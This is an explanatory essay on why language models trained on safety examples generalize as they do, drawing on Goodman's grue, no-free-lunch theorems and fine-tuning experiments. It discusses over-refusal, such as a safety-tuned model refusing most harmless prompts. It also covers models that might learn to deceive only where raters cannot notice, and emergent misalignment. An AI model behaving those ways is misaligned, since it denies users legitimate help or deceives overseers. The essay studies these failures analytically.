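# Whether AI Systems Learn Safety Rules from Examples Only Because They Were Trained on Human Text

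## What the dispute is about

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these models into assistants that are meant to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and stay within the limits the companies set. Nobody has a full definition of "harmful" to write into the software, so developers rely largely on examples: sample requests with good answers, or pairs of answers marked to show which one people preferred. The models then often handle new cases sensibly, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the models had already learned how people categorize things from the large amount of human writing they were trained on, and that the same examples would mislead a learner without that background.

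Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, ran an early and simple version of the procedure. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, on 20,000 ordinary instructions with sample answers. The trained model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked. They then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples mixed in. To make these examples, they drew random questions from a collection that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harm, and rephrased them as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). They paired each instruction with a safe answer, usually a refusal, written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these examples was enough to reduce harmful answers substantially.

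Some of the test requests came from a different source and asked the model to justify a dangerous tip, for instance to explain why pushing a potato into a car's exhaust pipe reduces pollution. The more safety examples the model had seen, the less often it complied. The training questions were drawn at random, so a few may have resembled these tips, but asking for a burglary guide is quite different from asking the model to justify a dangerous tip. The dispute is about why the model extended its refusals that far.

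The model's refusals fit more than one rule. The obvious explanation is that it learned the concept "harmful", but the results also show signs of other rules. With 2,000 safety examples, it gave over-cautious answers to more than half of a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how to kill weeds. When Bianchi and colleagues trained it on the original questions instead of the rephrased instructions, it complied with harmful instructions more often, which suggests that grammatical form may have been part of the rule.

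Newer models have the same mixed record. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 40,000 refusals, all of requests for political manipulation and propaganda. The model's rate of unsafe answers on three general collections of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are harmless, rose from 2% to 74%. It may have learned a rule much broader than refusing harmful requests, since refusing nearly everything that sounds alarming would also produce very few unsafe answers.

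*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which a model extended its safety training too narrowly. A larger Qwen model, trained on refusals in five domains, reached near-perfect refusal rates and refused benign requests less often than before, but it became less safe on adversarial prompts from outside those domains. An explanation therefore has to account for why models often extend safety rules correctly, but sometimes extend them far too widely or too narrowly.

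### The terms

All these experimenters used specification by example, meaning they showed a system what they wanted through labelled cases, demonstrations or preference judgments, without giving a full definition. This took little effort because most of the learning had already happened.

That earlier learning is pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why this simple-sounding task teaches so much. A model needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and it needs some account of each character's beliefs and goals to continue a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants.

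After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples or preference judgments to shape its behaviour. Forty thousand refusals is a lot for fine-tuning but very little compared with the pretraining text. Many developers also use reward training, a form of reinforcement learning that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a model encodes an input. If a request to pick a lock and a request to poison a dog set off similar patterns, training the model to refuse one will tend to make it refuse the other. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning leaves most representations in place: tools that break a pretrained model's activity into separate features usually still work on the fine-tuned version.

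Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit its examples equally well. Suppose a parent scolds a child for throwing a cup, a fork and a shoe indoors. The child could conclude that throwing hard things indoors is forbidden, or that cups, forks and shoes are off limits. Both rules fit all three scoldings, but only the first forbids throwing a spoon. This problem is called underdetermination, because a finite set of examples fits many rules that disagree about new cases. Which rule the child learns therefore depends on the inductive bias the child already had.

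The online essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* explains how pretraining could create such a leaning by comparing the model to a betting market in which many small predictors wager on the next word. At the start, simple predictors hold most of the money. By the end of pretraining, the money has moved to predictors that are good at human text, however complicated they are. Fine-tuning on a few helpful answers then moves money among predictors that are already rich. A strange rule that fits the new examples perfectly but earned nothing on human text has almost no money to bet.

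### The thesis in four claims

The explanation that opened this section can now be stated more exactly. According to the thesis, specifying safety by examples works for language models only because pretraining on human text gives them human inductive biases. That is really four claims:

- (a) Examples leave the rule open. Any set of refusals fits many rules that part ways on new cases.
- (b) Pretraining on human text supplies a bias that closes the gap, so that the model settles on roughly the rule people had in mind.
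- (c) Nothing else would close it.
- (d) An alien learner, given the same examples, would therefore go wrong.

Most of the evidence bears on (b). Researchers can test whether a model's concepts resemble people's, or whether changing the pretraining text changes what the model learns from the same fine-tuning examples. Such results are informative, but no number of them can justify the word "only", because showing that training on human text helps a model learn safety rules from examples doesn't show that nothing else would.

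The "only" in the claim requires (c), but other things besides human text might close the gap. The simplest is a better choice of examples. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 benign political prompts, built to closely resemble harmful ones, to one of their training sets. On new pairs of prompts, refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on the harmless side, and only from 91.88% to 87.72% on the harmful side. Their model was still pretrained, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it suggests that well-chosen examples can partly substitute for a learner's bias. A learner's architecture might also favour the right rules, or harm might be a natural enough category that any learner with wide experience of the world would discover it.

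Claim (c) is hard to test directly because the refusals are written in human language, which a learner that has never seen human text can't interpret. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as images, games, or models trained on less text or different text, and then argue that the results carry over. The claim is also very strong as worded, since one counterexample would refute it and no finite number of experiments could prove it. A weaker reading, which is at least arguable, is that nothing else now available would let a system learn the rule from so few examples.

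Claims (a) and (c) together imply (d), except that a learner with no useful bias might still find the right rule by luck. If (c) is false, some alien learners could do well, though others might still fail.

### What human text might pass on

Talk of "human biases" runs together several things that a model might get from human text.

Training on human text could give a model three things. The first is knowledge of what people mean by a word, which lets the model say which of two acts most people would call cruel. The second is a tendency to notice the features people notice, so that it groups new examples by who gets hurt rather than by which verb appears. The third is a disposition to act on those concepts, for example to avoid cruelty as well as recognise it.

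Bianchi and colleagues put some of their hateful test items to the models in two forms. When they asked for an opinion (do you think that this group is to blame?), even the model trained without safety examples gave a safe answer. When they told the same model to write a text arguing the hateful position, it produced one. The model had something like knowledge of what is harmful without the disposition to act on it. The gap between the two forms is clear, though the test doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the model had also been trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions whose sample answers came from another company's model.

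A model may also know the right distinction and fail to notice that it applies, because fine-tuning can attach refusals to the wrong feature. A model that refuses to say where to shoot a good photo, for example, presumably knows about photography. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced errors like this to the refusal statements in the training answers, which led models to rely on superficial cues. When they trained models only on the reasons for refusing, false refusals fell and safety stayed at a comparable level.

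As for disposition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, recalls an old phrase for the worry, "the genie knows but doesn't care". He thinks human concepts are more likely to shape a model's motives if the model has them early in training. Even so, a model could understand those concepts without being motivated by them.

The thesis is mainly about noticing, the tendency to pick out the human feature from among all the features the examples share. This tendency has to close the gap in (b). Knowledge is a precondition, since a model can't extend "harmful" correctly if nothing in it corresponds to harm. The fine-tuning examples are there largely to produce the disposition. The distinction matters for weighing evidence, because a high score on an ethics quiz shows that a model has knowledge but not which feature it would pick out in a fresh set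 of examples.

### Two senses of "alien"

The word "alien" in (d) can also mean two things. A learner can differ from today's language models in its architecture, meaning the design of the network and the procedure by which it learns, or in its data, if humans generated none of it. A new kind of network that learns from the same web pages and books is alien only in its architecture. A standard language-model network that learns only from the output of simple computer programs is alien only in its data. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is alien in both ways.

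Read strictly, the thesis is about training data. It predicts that any learner trained without human text will have trouble learning safety rules from examples, whatever its architecture, and it gives no reason to expect trouble from a new architecture trained on human text. Experiments on unfamiliar architectures therefore test a slightly different question, which is whether human text is enough by itself or works only with a particular kind of network. That question is open, since Marks and colleagues and their sharpest critics agree that the architecture of language models is already very different from that of the human brain.

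Carlsmith uses "alien" to describe how far a system's overall behaviour departs from a human-like alternative, however odd its inner workings are. That is a sensible thing to care about, but it can't be the meaning in (d). If "alien" meant "extends examples in ways people wouldn't", then (d) would be close to true by definition.

### Who disagrees

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* nearly states (b) outright, and its author doubts that the benefit would last once AI reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, writing for Anthropic, hold that fine-tuning mostly selects and refines a persona, a character the model learned to simulate from its training text. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would be fatal to humanity. In the online supplement *If AIs are trained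 on human data*, they grant that such data makes human concepts more salient, but they think it helps little. Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, is less worried than they are about AI systems with somewhat alien motives.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes comes closest to (c) and (d). In *Foom & Doom 2* and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he attributes the good behaviour of current language models to their imitation of people, and expects a later kind of AI that learns by reinforcement, as he thinks brains do. Its algorithms would be closer to the human brain's than any language model's are. It could also read everything people have written, but it would use the text only as information about the world and would not be trained to reproduce it.

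## Why examples alone do not settle what a safety rule means

The child who was scolded for throwing a cup, a fork and a shoe faced a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman put in general form in 1954, using the invented colour word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Suppose a gemologist has examined many emeralds before *t*, and all of them were green. All of them were also grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* explains, these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to exactly the same degree. Yet if nobody examines the next emerald until after *t*, the first hypothesis predicts that it will be green and the second that it will be blue.

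A set of examples can fit more than one safety rule. Suppose raters mark the answers in which a model deceives the user, hoping the model will learn "do not deceive". If the raters catch every deception, their marks fit "do not deceive in ways a rater would notice" equally well. If they miss a few, the second rule fits better, because the missed deceptions count as acceptable answers in the data. The two rules differ on deceptive answers too technical for any rater to check, which is where developers most need the model to have learned the first rule. The marks may also leave more ordinary questions open, such as whether a bluff in a card game or a true statement chosen to mislead counts as deception.

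Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. This was his answer to the natural complaint that "grue" is rigged because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" doesn't. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, a green thing is one that is grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. The two languages are symmetrical, and nothing in their grammar or logic shows which is right for making predictions.

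Goodman's own solution was that people favour "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in far more predictions than "grue". This supports the thesis a little, since human writing is largely a record of the concepts people have used to describe and predict things. But Goodman was describing how people choose, and a learner with a different history could have well-entrenched concepts of its own. His argument gives no reason to think those concepts would be like or unlike ours.

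### Counting the rules

Suppose a request to a chatbot has only five yes/no features: whether it concerns a weapon, asks for step-by-step instructions, names a real person, is part of a story, and comes from someone who claims to be a professional. That makes 2⁵ = 32 kinds of request. A rule labels each kind harmful or harmless, so there are 2³² possible rules, about 4.3 billion.

If a developer labels 20 of the 32 kinds of request, the other 12 could each be harmful or harmless, so 2¹² = 4,096 rules still fit the labels. For any unlabelled kind, half of those rules (2,048) classify it as harmful and half as harmless. Labelling 11 more kinds would leave two rules, which would differ on the last kind. Each label rules out half the remaining rules but gives no information about any other kind of request.

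To get further, a learner has to favour some rules over others. Suppose it considers only rules of the form "harmful when all of these conditions hold". Each of the five features can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are only 3⁵ = 243 such rules. If the true rule is "harmful when the request concerns a weapon and asks for step-by-step instructions", then labels for 20 randomly chosen kinds of request will rule out every other rule more than nine times in ten. But the restriction also means that the learner could never acquire the rule "harmful when exactly one of these two features is present", however many examples it saw.

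The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning extend this point to every possible learning method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal that vary in temperature, colour and smell, giving eight possible bowls and 256 ways of sorting them into tasty and not tasty. After someone has tried six bowls, there are four possible ways to sort the remaining two. Any method will predict both bowls correctly in one of the four cases, one bowl in two cases, and neither in the last, so its average error is one half, the same as a coin toss. This holds even for a method that predicts new bowls will taste the opposite of similar old ones.

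David Wolpert, who published early versions of the theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. The average treats every possible labelling as equally likely, and his critics replied that this assumes a random world, in which past cases carry no information about new ones. All methods tie in such a world because none can learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that Wolpert never justified the assumption. They defend a weaker result that doesn't need it, namely that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Each learner has an inductive bias that suits it to some situations and not others.

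So claim (a) holds. The theorems give much less support to the rest of the thesis, because they don't establish where a good bias has to come from. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) cites experiments in which networks of different designs learned from the same ambiguous data. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, inferred rules based on nested structure, while convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, inferred rules based on linear order. Since the data were the same, the difference must have come from the architecture.

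### What a few examples can achieve

People often learn a concept from three or four examples. *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum, proposes an explanation of how they do this. In his number game, a computer program accepts only numbers that fit a simple concept, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". The player sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept.

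The account rests on Bayes' rule, which Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, write for this game as

P(h | X) = P(X | h) · P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) · P(h′)

Here h is a possible rule, X is the set of examples, and the sum runs over all the rules the player considers. The prior, P(h), is how plausible the rule seemed before the player saw any examples, and it reflects the player's inductive bias. The likelihood, P(X | h), is how probable these examples would be if the rule were true.

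Tenenbaum bases the likelihood on the size principle, which assumes that someone picks the examples at random from the numbers that satisfy the rule. Each example then has a probability of 1/n under a rule that covers n numbers, and a rule that excludes any of the examples has a likelihood of zero. In Tenenbaum's earlier work on concepts shaped like rectangles on a graph, the same principle favoured rectangles that fit tightly around the examples.

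Suppose the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64, and the game uses whole numbers from 1 to 100.

| Rule | Numbers covered | Probability of the four examples | Compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | about 4,800 times lower |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | the same |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | about 2 times higher |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 | about 5 times higher |

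All four examples are even, but they are also all powers of two, which would be a strange coincidence if the rule were "even numbers". By the size principle, the examples are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers", which is how four examples can be so informative.

The lower half of the table shows the limits of the principle. "Powers of two except 32" fits the examples better than "powers of two" by a factor of (6/5)⁴, and a bare list of the examples fits best of all. A learner that used likelihood alone would always choose the rule that covers only the examples, so it would never generalize. People reject the exception for 32 because it seems arbitrary, which is a judgement about the prior. Here the prior only has to favour "powers of two" by a little more than 2 to 1 over the version with the exception and 5 to 1 over the list, but the learner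 needs some preference of this kind before it sees the examples. In safety training, the missing case might be a language. If none of the sample refusals is in Portuguese, "refuse harmful requests except in Portuguese" has the same slight advantage over "refuse harmful requests".

Safety training also breaks the assumption that examples are picked at random. Bianchi and colleagues, for instance, used deliberately provocative questions, which are not a random sample of everything harmful. Developers also often collect requests first and label them harmful or harmless afterwards. Every rule that fits then gives the labels a probability of 1, so narrow rules lose their advantage over broad ones and the choice depends entirely on the prior. It is also unclear how much people rely on the size principle. Bazigaran and Sohn compared people's recorded answers with the Bayesian model and with language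 models, which generalized less flexibly. A version of the Bayesian model without the size principle matched people slightly better than the baseline version did, with an average divergence of 0.33 against 0.36, where 0 is a perfect match.

### Magical categories

Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI safety in 2008, in a dispute with Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 training machines to recognize happiness from human faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence could easily tell a tiny picture from a person.

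Yudkowsky replied that a machine can tell two things apart without knowing which of them belongs in a category. Suppose the training set contains three photographs of human smiles, marked positive, and photographs of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked negative. Later the machine encounters a fourth human smile and a molecular smiley face. It can distinguish them, but one rule that fits the training set counts only the human smile as positive, and another counts both. Nothing in the photographs favours the first rule, which is right because of what the programmers wanted. Yudkowsky used the term "magical categories" for the mistake of using a short word such as "smile" or "good" and assuming that a few examples will convey everything one means by it.

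He added a more troubling point: the people labelling the examples may not have settled the rule themselves. A machine couldn't learn from photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether it is murder to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the moral considerations relevant to that question wouldn't affect how anyone labelled the photographs. A machine can learn from examples only the parts of a concept that affected the labels.

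The argument shows that a learner could fit every example and still go wrong, but not that it would. Whether a given machine extends "smile" to molecular smiley faces depends on its inductive bias, and Yudkowsky had no particular machine to examine. His argument therefore supports (a) but leaves (b) open, because human text might supply the bias that the photographs don't. Hibbard's answer doesn't settle the matter either, because it addresses what the machine knows and not which category its training turned into a motive.

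### Would more examples be enough?

One response is for developers to use more examples, and more varied ones. This works well in the number game. Drawing 32 rules out "powers of two except 32", and there is only about a 3% chance of not drawing it in 20 random draws from the six powers of two. Varied examples also help with safety rules. López-Ávila and colleagues' benign political prompts presumably reduced mistaken refusals by contradicting a rule close to "refuse anything that sounds like propaganda".

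This works because the developers could guess which wrong rule the model was likely to learn and write examples against it. They can't do that for wrong rules nobody has thought of, and they can't cover every kind of request. With 100 yes/no features instead of five, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ kinds of request, or about 10³⁰, and 40,000 labels would cover almost none of them.

Some examples also can't be collected in time. Raters can't label deceptions they wouldn't notice, and no one can observe today how a system will behave once it is powerful enough not to need its developers' approval. The usual statistical guarantees about performance on new cases don't help, because they assume that the new cases come from the same source as the training examples.

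Even complete data on human choices would not fully determine what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer trying to infer a person's values from their behaviour. They represent the person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

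Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit an agent's behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into actions. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward and produce the same behavior regardless. A woman who buys a lottery ticket every week might enjoy the excitement, or want money and misjudge the odds, or want to be poor and be bad at achieving it. Watching her for longer won't help, because the proof applies even to an observer who knows what she would do in every possible situation.

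Preference judgments have the same weakness. A rater who picks the more flattering of two answers may like flattery, or may want accuracy and mistake a warm, confident tone for accuracy. A model that learns from the choice has to treat it as a preference for one or the other.

### Would a preference for simplicity be enough?

Another reply is that learners don't need human biases, because a general preference for simple rules would be enough. "Powers of two" is simpler than "powers of two except 32", and "do not deceive" is simpler than a rule with a clause about raters. Scientists prefer simple theories, and the preference serves them well.

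Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply for the problem of inferring preferences. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any pair of reward and planner that fits the behaviour can generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But several absurd pairs are almost that simple. In one, the person values nothing and acts out of pure habit. In another, the person values doing exactly what they do at every moment, and so never makes a mistake. A realistic pair has to include a great deal more, such as how far an irrelevant number sways people's judgement of what something is worth, and why it seems to sway them more for chocolate than for wine. They also showed that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program, so simplicity barely distinguishes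 what people want from the opposite.

The claim that realistic pairs are more complex is a conjecture, and one reasonable objection is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might itself work by stating what the person wants and how they reason. The absurd pairs would then have to contain the realistic one, and a search for short programs would find the realistic one first. This objection is weaker against the reversed pair. At best, the true pair is shorter by the few symbols needed to reverse the signs, and a difference that small could disappear in another programming language.

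People can infer what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation. Human text, including novels, court reports and gossip, is full of judgements that rely on these assumptions to separate what someone wanted from what they got wrong. A model that learned to reproduce those judgements could pick up the assumptions without having to derive them from behaviour, which is one reason to take (b) seriously.

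A more general problem with simplicity is that how simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it, as Goodman showed with "grue". For a speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "all emeralds are grue" is a simpler hypothesis than "all emeralds are green". Similarly, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output depends on the programming language. Switching between two languages changes that length by at most a fixed amount, but the amount can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages. One could design a language in which the correct account of human preferences is the shortest, but only by knowing that account beforehand.

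Some writers have tried to solve this problem. The online essay *The New Riddle of Induction* proposes that there is a neutral perspective on colour, although a reasoner can't be certain of having it. If the world itself does favour some concepts, learners with very different histories might converge on them, which would count against (c). Learning theory offers more modest support. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), it can justify a preference for simple rules relative to a chosen set of candidate rules, but not the choice of that set. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) defend methods that look for short rules as a practical basis for learning, and reject the claim that methods favouring the most complex rules would do as well. They may well be right, but how short a rule is still depends on the language used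 to write it.

The shortest rule that fits a set of refusals may be the wrong one, even in plain English. "Refuse anything that sounds dangerous" is much shorter than an accurate account of harm, and a model that learned something close to it would refuse many harmless prompts, as Qwen3-8B did. A preference for short rules would favour the intended rule only in a language where "harmful" is a short word whose meaning already includes the usual exceptions. English is such a language for its speakers because they learned the exceptions along with the word.

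## How pretraining on human text changes which rule a learner picks

Pretraining may let a language model learn, through small adjustments, a rule that would take pages of conditions to write out. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) compare neural networks with human thinking and conclude that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. The most direct evidence comes from grammar experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They show fairly clearly that pretraining changes which rule a network picks, but much less clearly how human-like the change is, and none of them tested a safety rule.

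### From prediction to available features

To predict human text well, a model has to track the distinctions that writers draw. For example, "Maya took her neighbour's car after he gave her the keys" and "Maya took her neighbour's car after she found the keys on his desk" use nearly the same words, but people tend to continue them differently. After the second sentence, the neighbour is more likely to be angry, and Maya is more likely to apologise or meet a police officer. A model that tracks whether the neighbour agreed will predict these continuations better than one that only tracks cars and keys. The same distinction helps predict medical forms, court reports and stories about break-ups, so training keeps strengthening the internal activity that marks it, and nobody has to label any sentence "without consent" for this to happen.

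Pretraining favours only distinctions that affect what people write. A deception that no writer ever noticed leaves little trace in text. Pretraining also favours many distinctions with no moral importance, such as whether a passage is a recipe or whether its title is in capitals. Harm and consent are therefore just two of a very large number of features in a pretrained model, and fine-tuning still has to determine which features the learned rule uses.

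Fine-tuning tends to pick features the model already encodes strongly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that every request in the fine-tuning examples either would hurt someone and contains an alarming word, or does neither. The model encodes harm as +3 or −3 and the alarming word as +1 or −1, and fine-tuning learns one weight for each, starting from zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. In this example, that amount is proportional to the size of the signal, so the weight on harm grows three times as fast. Because that weight also multiplies a signal three times as large, harm has nine times as much influence on the answer (3 × 3 against 1 × 1). When someone asks how to kill weeds, the absence of harm therefore outweighs the alarming word, and the model answers. If the two strengths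 were reversed, the model would learn from the same examples to refuse that request.

Real fine-tuning is more complicated, because it adjusts many layers at once and can change the features themselves. But any method that learns in small steps will tend to use features that are already easy to read off. These may include features that nobody wanted the model to use, which is one proposed explanation of emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can lead to broad bad behaviour.

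### The text as a prior

Bayes' rule, applied earlier to the number game, also gives a compact way to describe this. Write D for the pretraining text and X for the fine-tuning examples. Then

P(h | D, X) ∝ P(X | h) · P(h | D)

The last term is the plausibility of rule h after pretraining and before fine-tuning. What the learner concluded from the text becomes its prior for the examples. (The formula assumes that the text carries no further information about the examples once the rule is known.)

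Now take two rules, h₁ and h₂, that fit the examples equally well. P(X | h) is the same for both and cancels:

P(h₁ | D, X) / P(h₂ | D, X) = P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D)

Ambiguous examples therefore don't change the odds that pretraining set. If pretraining made "would hurt someone" 50 times as plausible as "contains an alarming word", it will still be 50 times as plausible after ten or ten thousand ambiguous refusals.

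To find out which rule a model tends to pick, researchers can fine-tune it on examples that fit two rules and then test it on cases where the rules give different answers. Since the examples don't favour either rule, the model's choice must come from its inductive bias. Linguists developed the method to study how people learn language, and several groups have since applied it to pretrained networks.

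### Fine-tuning on ambiguous sentences

Warstadt and Bowman tested this on BERT, an early pretrained language model, in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020). One task was to decide whether the verb in a sentence's inner clause was in the past tense. "The critic who sang arias praised a lady" counted as past and "The critic who sings arias praised a lady" as present. In every training sentence, the inner clause came before the main verb, so a rule about the inner clause and a rule about the first verb gave the same answers. The test sentences put the main verb first, as in "The critic praised a lady who sings arias", where the first verb is past and the inner one is present.

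Researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of BERT, and the median copy sorted over 99% of the test pairs by the inner clause. Random guessing would get 25%, because a pair counted only if the model got both sentences right. All 20 copies also scored above 99% on a task about questions such as "Has the man seen the cat who is going?", and the median was over 92% on a task about words like "himself". But the median was close to zero on a task about words like "any", which need a negative in the right place, though people can misjudge similar sentences too.

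The tense task is the most useful of the four because BERT had to form a new rule for it, since reading ordinary text doesn't involve sorting sentences by the tense of an inner verb. The other three tasks were to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, which BERT might have learned during pretraining, so fine-tuning may only have had to bring out a rule it already had. In safety training, a model might already have a rule close to "harmful" that the refusals bring out, or it might have to build a company's particular policy from features it has.

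Warstadt and Bowman didn't run the same tests on a network without pretraining. They relied on older experiments with questions, in which five of six network designs without much pretraining preferred the rule based on word order. So their results show that BERT has a bias towards sentence structure, but don't prove that pretraining caused it.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining. They trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, from scratch: three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They compared these with the standard RoBERTa, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. Each of their 20 tasks paired a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with a surface feature, such as whether the sentence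 contains "the". The two features always went together in the training sentences and always conflicted in the test sentences.

Before running the ambiguous tasks, Warstadt and colleagues checked whether each model could learn each feature from unambiguous examples. Most could, even after little pretraining, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly on two of the four grammatical features, and they excluded the runs that failed. On the ambiguous tasks, the models with up to 1 billion words of pretraining favoured the surface rules overall. Only the standard RoBERTa leaned towards the grammatical rules, and it still chose a surface rule much of the time. The overall preference therefore shifts from surface to grammatical rules somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining.

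A model can detect a feature without preferring to use it, and this distinction matters for the thesis. After 100 million words of pretraining, a model can tell whether a main verb ends in "-ing", but if the word "the" predicts the labels equally well, it will probably use "the". Most of the extra pretraining went into learning which features to use, long after the model could detect them.

The change was more gradual than the ambiguous tasks alone suggest. Warstadt and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a few added sentences whose labels fitted the grammatical rule and contradicted the surface one. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these sentences to adopt the grammatical rule.

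| Words of pretraining | Clarifying sentences per 10,000 before the grammatical rule overtakes |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully overtakes, even with 100 |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already partway there with none |

These figures give a rough exchange rate between pretraining and well-chosen examples.

The networks also treated surface features differently from one another. Most ignored sentence length even without clarifying examples, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case. It is hard to see why a person would favor capital letters so strongly over length. The standard RoBERTa was a single model, and its pretraining text included news and web pages that the smaller collections lacked, so the variety of the text may explain some of the difference between it and the networks pretrained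 on those collections.

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, tested whether the kind of pretraining text affects which rule a model learns. In the main task, models turned statements into yes/no questions by moving a verb such as "has" to the front. In the training sentences, the verb to move was always the first such verb. In the test sentences, another such verb came before it, so a model that had learned to move the first one would produce an ungrammatical question.

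After pretraining on 5 million words of speech to young children, a small network moved the right verb in 73% of the test sentences. A network of the same design did so in 67% after 100 million words of web text, and in 27% after 100 million words of Wikipedia. With Wikipedia, it needed 1 billion words to get past half. Mueller and Linzen say simpler language reduces the amount of text needed by an order of magnitude. The reduction could be larger on these figures, but the exact ratio isn't known because they mostly varied the amount of text in tenfold steps. They suggest that short sentences and a small vocabulary make the structure of a language easier to find.

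People wrote or spoke all of this text, yet different collections gave the network quite different biases. On a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, the network pretrained on 100 million words of Wikipedia followed the structural rule 98% of the time, so pretraining had given it the right bias for one construction and the wrong one for another. Adding the children's speech to the 100 million words of Wikipedia or web text made no significant difference, which should worry anyone who hopes to instil a bias by adding a little of the right text to a large collection.

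The number of layers also mattered. When Mueller and Linzen cut it from eight to two, the score fell from 73% to 49% after pretraining on children's speech, and from 46% to 8% after pretraining on about 10 million words of Wikipedia. They also cite earlier studies in which networks without pretraining, including transformers, failed to follow sentence structure on similar tasks. Chemla and Nefdt pointed to experiments in which transformers preferred nested rules without pretraining, but that preference apparently doesn't extend to English questions. For this kind of rule, the network needs both enough suitable text and enough layers to use it.

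### Where the comparison with Bayes' rule breaks down

The experiments support treating pretraining as a prior, but they also show that this is only an analogy. A learner that followed Bayes' rule exactly would always reach the same conclusion from the same prior and examples. Warstadt and Bowman's 20 copies of BERT shared the same pretraining, fine-tuning sentences and settings, and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. On the task with "himself", some copies were nearly perfect and others were right only about half the time, so which rule a model picks can depend on those random weights.

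Counterexamples also have less effect than they would on an ideal Bayesian learner. Such a learner, choosing between two exact rules, would abandon the surface rule at the first sentence that contradicted it, because the likelihood of that rule would fall to zero. Ten such sentences in 10,000 were generally not enough to make RoBERTa pretrained on 1 billion words abandon the surface rule. A Bayesian model could fit this result if it allowed for mistaken labels or included rules of the form "the surface rule, with these ten exceptions". But these additions would only describe the behaviour after the fact, and nobody could have used them to predict that the switch would come between 10 and 30 counterexamples.

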